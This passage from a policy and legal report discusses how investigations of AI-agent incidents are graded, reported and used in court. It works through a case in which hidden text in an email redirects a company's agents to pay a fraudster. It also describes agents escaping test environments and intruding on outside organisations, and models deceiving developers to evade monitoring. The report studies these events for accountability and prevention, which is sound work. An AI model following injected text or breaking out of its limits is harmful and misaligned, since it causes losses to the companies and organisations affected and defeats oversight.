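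The limits encourage investigators to be careful, but they are stricter than the law, since courts regularly rely on unsealed records, testimony and inference. The scheme also requires proof of causation before identification, which is not always necessary. None of the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion describes sealed logs or a full replay, so the whole investigation would stay at E0. Yet the matches between the two companies' records were enough to show whose agents had broken in, and OpenAI confirmed it. The scheme would be better if it graded the identity of the principal separately from the cause.

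### The $9,400 payment with good and poor records

With good records, the purchasing company has sealed recorders at all five capture points and a saved state for replays. The provider still has the same model, and the bank and the provider publish hashes of their own logs. With poor records, the company has an ordinary log that its staff can edit, the provider has deleted its copies, and the model is no longer available.

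| Finding | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| The reader agent opened the email and then wrote the account number to memory | E1 | E0 |
| The hidden text sent the money to the fraudster | E2, from the replays | E0 |
| The waiver allowed the loss | E2, but only with separate evidence of how the clerk would have acted | E0 |
| The company's own payer agent sent the transfer | E3, because the harness, provider and bank records agree | E0, although the bank's record supports it |
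| A named person wrote the email | Not established | Not established |

The company might still win a civil case even if the records are poor. Suppose the email is still in the mailbox and contains an account number that appears in no earlier document, and the bank's statement shows a transfer to that account. A judge could reasonably find it more likely than not that the email caused the payment to go to the wrong account.

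Poor records would hurt the company more in a claim against the framework maker. The company would have to show that the false number passed through the shared memory, and its only evidence would be a log that its own staff could have changed.

A prosecutor who finds the fraudster and charges wire fraud under US law must prove a scheme to defraud and intent, but not that the scheme succeeded. The prosecutor might be able to do this with the email, the bank account and evidence linking both to one person, without replaying the agents.

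### Trade secrets and the right to inspect the system

People need access to evidence to challenge it fairly, but the evidence often belongs to a company that wants to keep it secret. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), developers of forensic tools may not want to disclose error rates, training data or validation studies. Sardianos and colleagues cite research finding that defendants routinely cannot inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them. Under the Advisory Committee's draft note on Rule 707, judges would consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access, for example through research licences.

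Judges can protect secrets without blocking a challenge to the evidence by limiting disclosure to the lawyers and experts, reviewing material in private, or appointing a neutral expert. If the party offering the evidence still refuses access, the judge can exclude that evidence.

With HANSARD's published hashes, a provider can disclose only the entries that a court orders, and the other side can confirm that a model call is genuine without seeing the model's weights. But a genuine record of one call does not show what the model would have done without the hidden text. The provider could let the other side's expert test this by submitting altered inputs to the preserved model and receiving the outputs. That access would be enough for a replay, but not for measurements inside the model.

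The case for access is strongest in a criminal trial, because the defendant may go to prison. The committee notes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, and that a jury may find its output hard to doubt. If the prosecution relies on a system that the defence cannot test, it is safer to exclude the output. In a civil case, the defendant often holds the secret information, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive allows a court to presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence.

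### Who should investigate

The developer can start investigating first and see the most, because it has the model, the logs and the staff who made the decisions. It should therefore preserve the evidence and report the facts early. But it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding, so somebody else should decide whether it acted responsibly.

The contract limits how independent a hired outside investigator can be. OpenAI, for example, limited what the METR and Redwood researchers could examine and publish. Better terms would let the investigator choose the records, rerun the model and publish without approval, with narrow exceptions for security and personal data.

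Insurers could demand such terms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they approve technical responders in advance and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. A company that wants its claim paid would then have a reason to keep good records. But insurers have a stake in the findings, because they save money when a finding fits an exclusion in the policy.

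A regulator can compel answers. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the European Commission's AI Office can now inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. These powers apply to certain AI systems, including those a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. But staff who know their answers may lead to a fine will answer through lawyers.

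In aviation, a separate body investigates the causes of accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, but it does not regulate airlines or fine them. Manufacturers and airlines may contribute technical staff to its investigations, but lawyers and insurers may not take part. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits, although courts can use its investigators' factual findings. International rules state that the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents.

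One argument for separating the search for causes from decisions about responsibility is that people are more candid when what they say cannot get them fired or their employer sued. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test run continue, and their reasons matter for preventing another intrusion. They are unlikely to discuss those reasons freely while California is suing. For smaller events in aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintended violations they report promptly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar anonymous database at NIST, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

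Holding separate safety and liability inquiries into one incident costs more, and victims may have to prove facts that the safety investigator already knows. A company could also try to shield damaging documents from the liability inquiry by giving them to the safety inquiry, where evidence is protected. Witnesses' candour matters less where logs contain most of the evidence, because a lawsuit does not change what the logs recorded. Unlike aviation rules, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives incident reports two purposes, early warning and accountability.

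It would be best to publish the timeline, traces and replay results for anyone to use, including courts, but keep interviews and the analysis of causes out of lawsuits. A standing body could do this, though it would have to choose its cases because agent incidents are far more frequent than airliner crashes. It could sensibly prioritize severe incidents and new kinds of failure, and investigate a random sample of the rest to find what companies are missing.

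### Present duties to report incidents

The main reporting rules cover only certain companies and certain kinds of harm:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", which the Code sets at 2 to 15 days |
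| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Article 73 has little practical effect yet because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the Commission has not published its final guidance on Article 73.

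Once it takes effect, Article 73 will also restrict how a provider investigates. The provider must investigate without delay, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the first report may be incomplete. This is a good rule because few companies could finish a series of replays in 15 days. An early, incomplete notice would also have been better for Australia after the Medicare breach.

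Providers that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models must also send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also track relevant information before anything goes wrong. The Commission's reason, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is that the early signs are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a provider notices an incident.

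These laws leave out most near misses. Sidhu and colleagues set out California's four kinds of "critical safety incident", which New York's law adopts. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it might not qualify unless the fourth kind applies. The warning of 27 June would be even harder to fit into any of the four kinds. When an agent breaks out of its limits, a safety investigator would want to hear about it before the agent does damage.

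Companies sometimes report more than the law clearly requires. On 7 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and no serious harm to property was apparent. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes such reports less risky because signatories agree that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also requires them to consider near misses when assessing risks, although the AI Act never mentions near misses. The Commission did not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

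OpenAI also publishes cases itself. By 16 October it had released 19 accounts of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month. Other developers can use these accounts to recognise similar failures, but not to estimate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the company chooses which cases to publish and outsiders do not know how many runs it searched.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

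The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026 after judging the documents they had volunteered to be inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The questions, which covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

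The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was officially still assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

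The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts some research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The important evidence would then be what each company knew about its test environment and how it responded to earlier warnings, and the Commission would not need to establish why the agents chose their targets. The Commission also asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU.

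### Minimum contents of a report fit for adjudication

The Code of Practice requires a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. A court or regulator also has to be able to test the findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for methods and custody that can survive a challenge, an explanation that non-specialists can follow, and an honest account of uncertainty. At a minimum, the report should contain:

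1. **The harm and the question.** What happened to whom, and which disputed points the report addresses.
2. **The investigators' position.** Who paid them, who set the scope, what access they had and who could remove text.
3. **The evidence.** An inventory with hashes and the chain of custody, and a list of what is missing and why.
4. **The system.** The model version, settings, permissions and instructions at the time, with the proof that later tests used the same ones.
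5. **The timeline.** Original and corrected times, with unknown events marked as unknown.
6. **The findings.** Each one separately, with its evidence, its grade and the explanations that the investigators rejected.
7. **The causal tests.** Every change, the number of runs, the rates of harm with intervals, the stubs, and any assumptions about people.
8. **The tools.** The version and prompts of each AI analyst, and its error rate or a statement that nobody has measured it.
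9. **The facts about responsibility.** Who could have prevented the harm, what they knew and which duties they had, without a verdict on liability.
10. **The repairs.** What the company changed and when, including changes that prevent further tests.
11. **Access.** How the other side can examine the records and repeat the tests.

For the $9,400 payment, all of this might fit in ten pages. The finding about the email could read: "The hidden text caused the payment to go to the fraudster's account (grade E2). The money went there in 96 of 100 replays with the text and in none of 100 without it. We used the model version recorded in the trace, and stand-ins for the mailbox and the bank. We did not establish who wrote the email."
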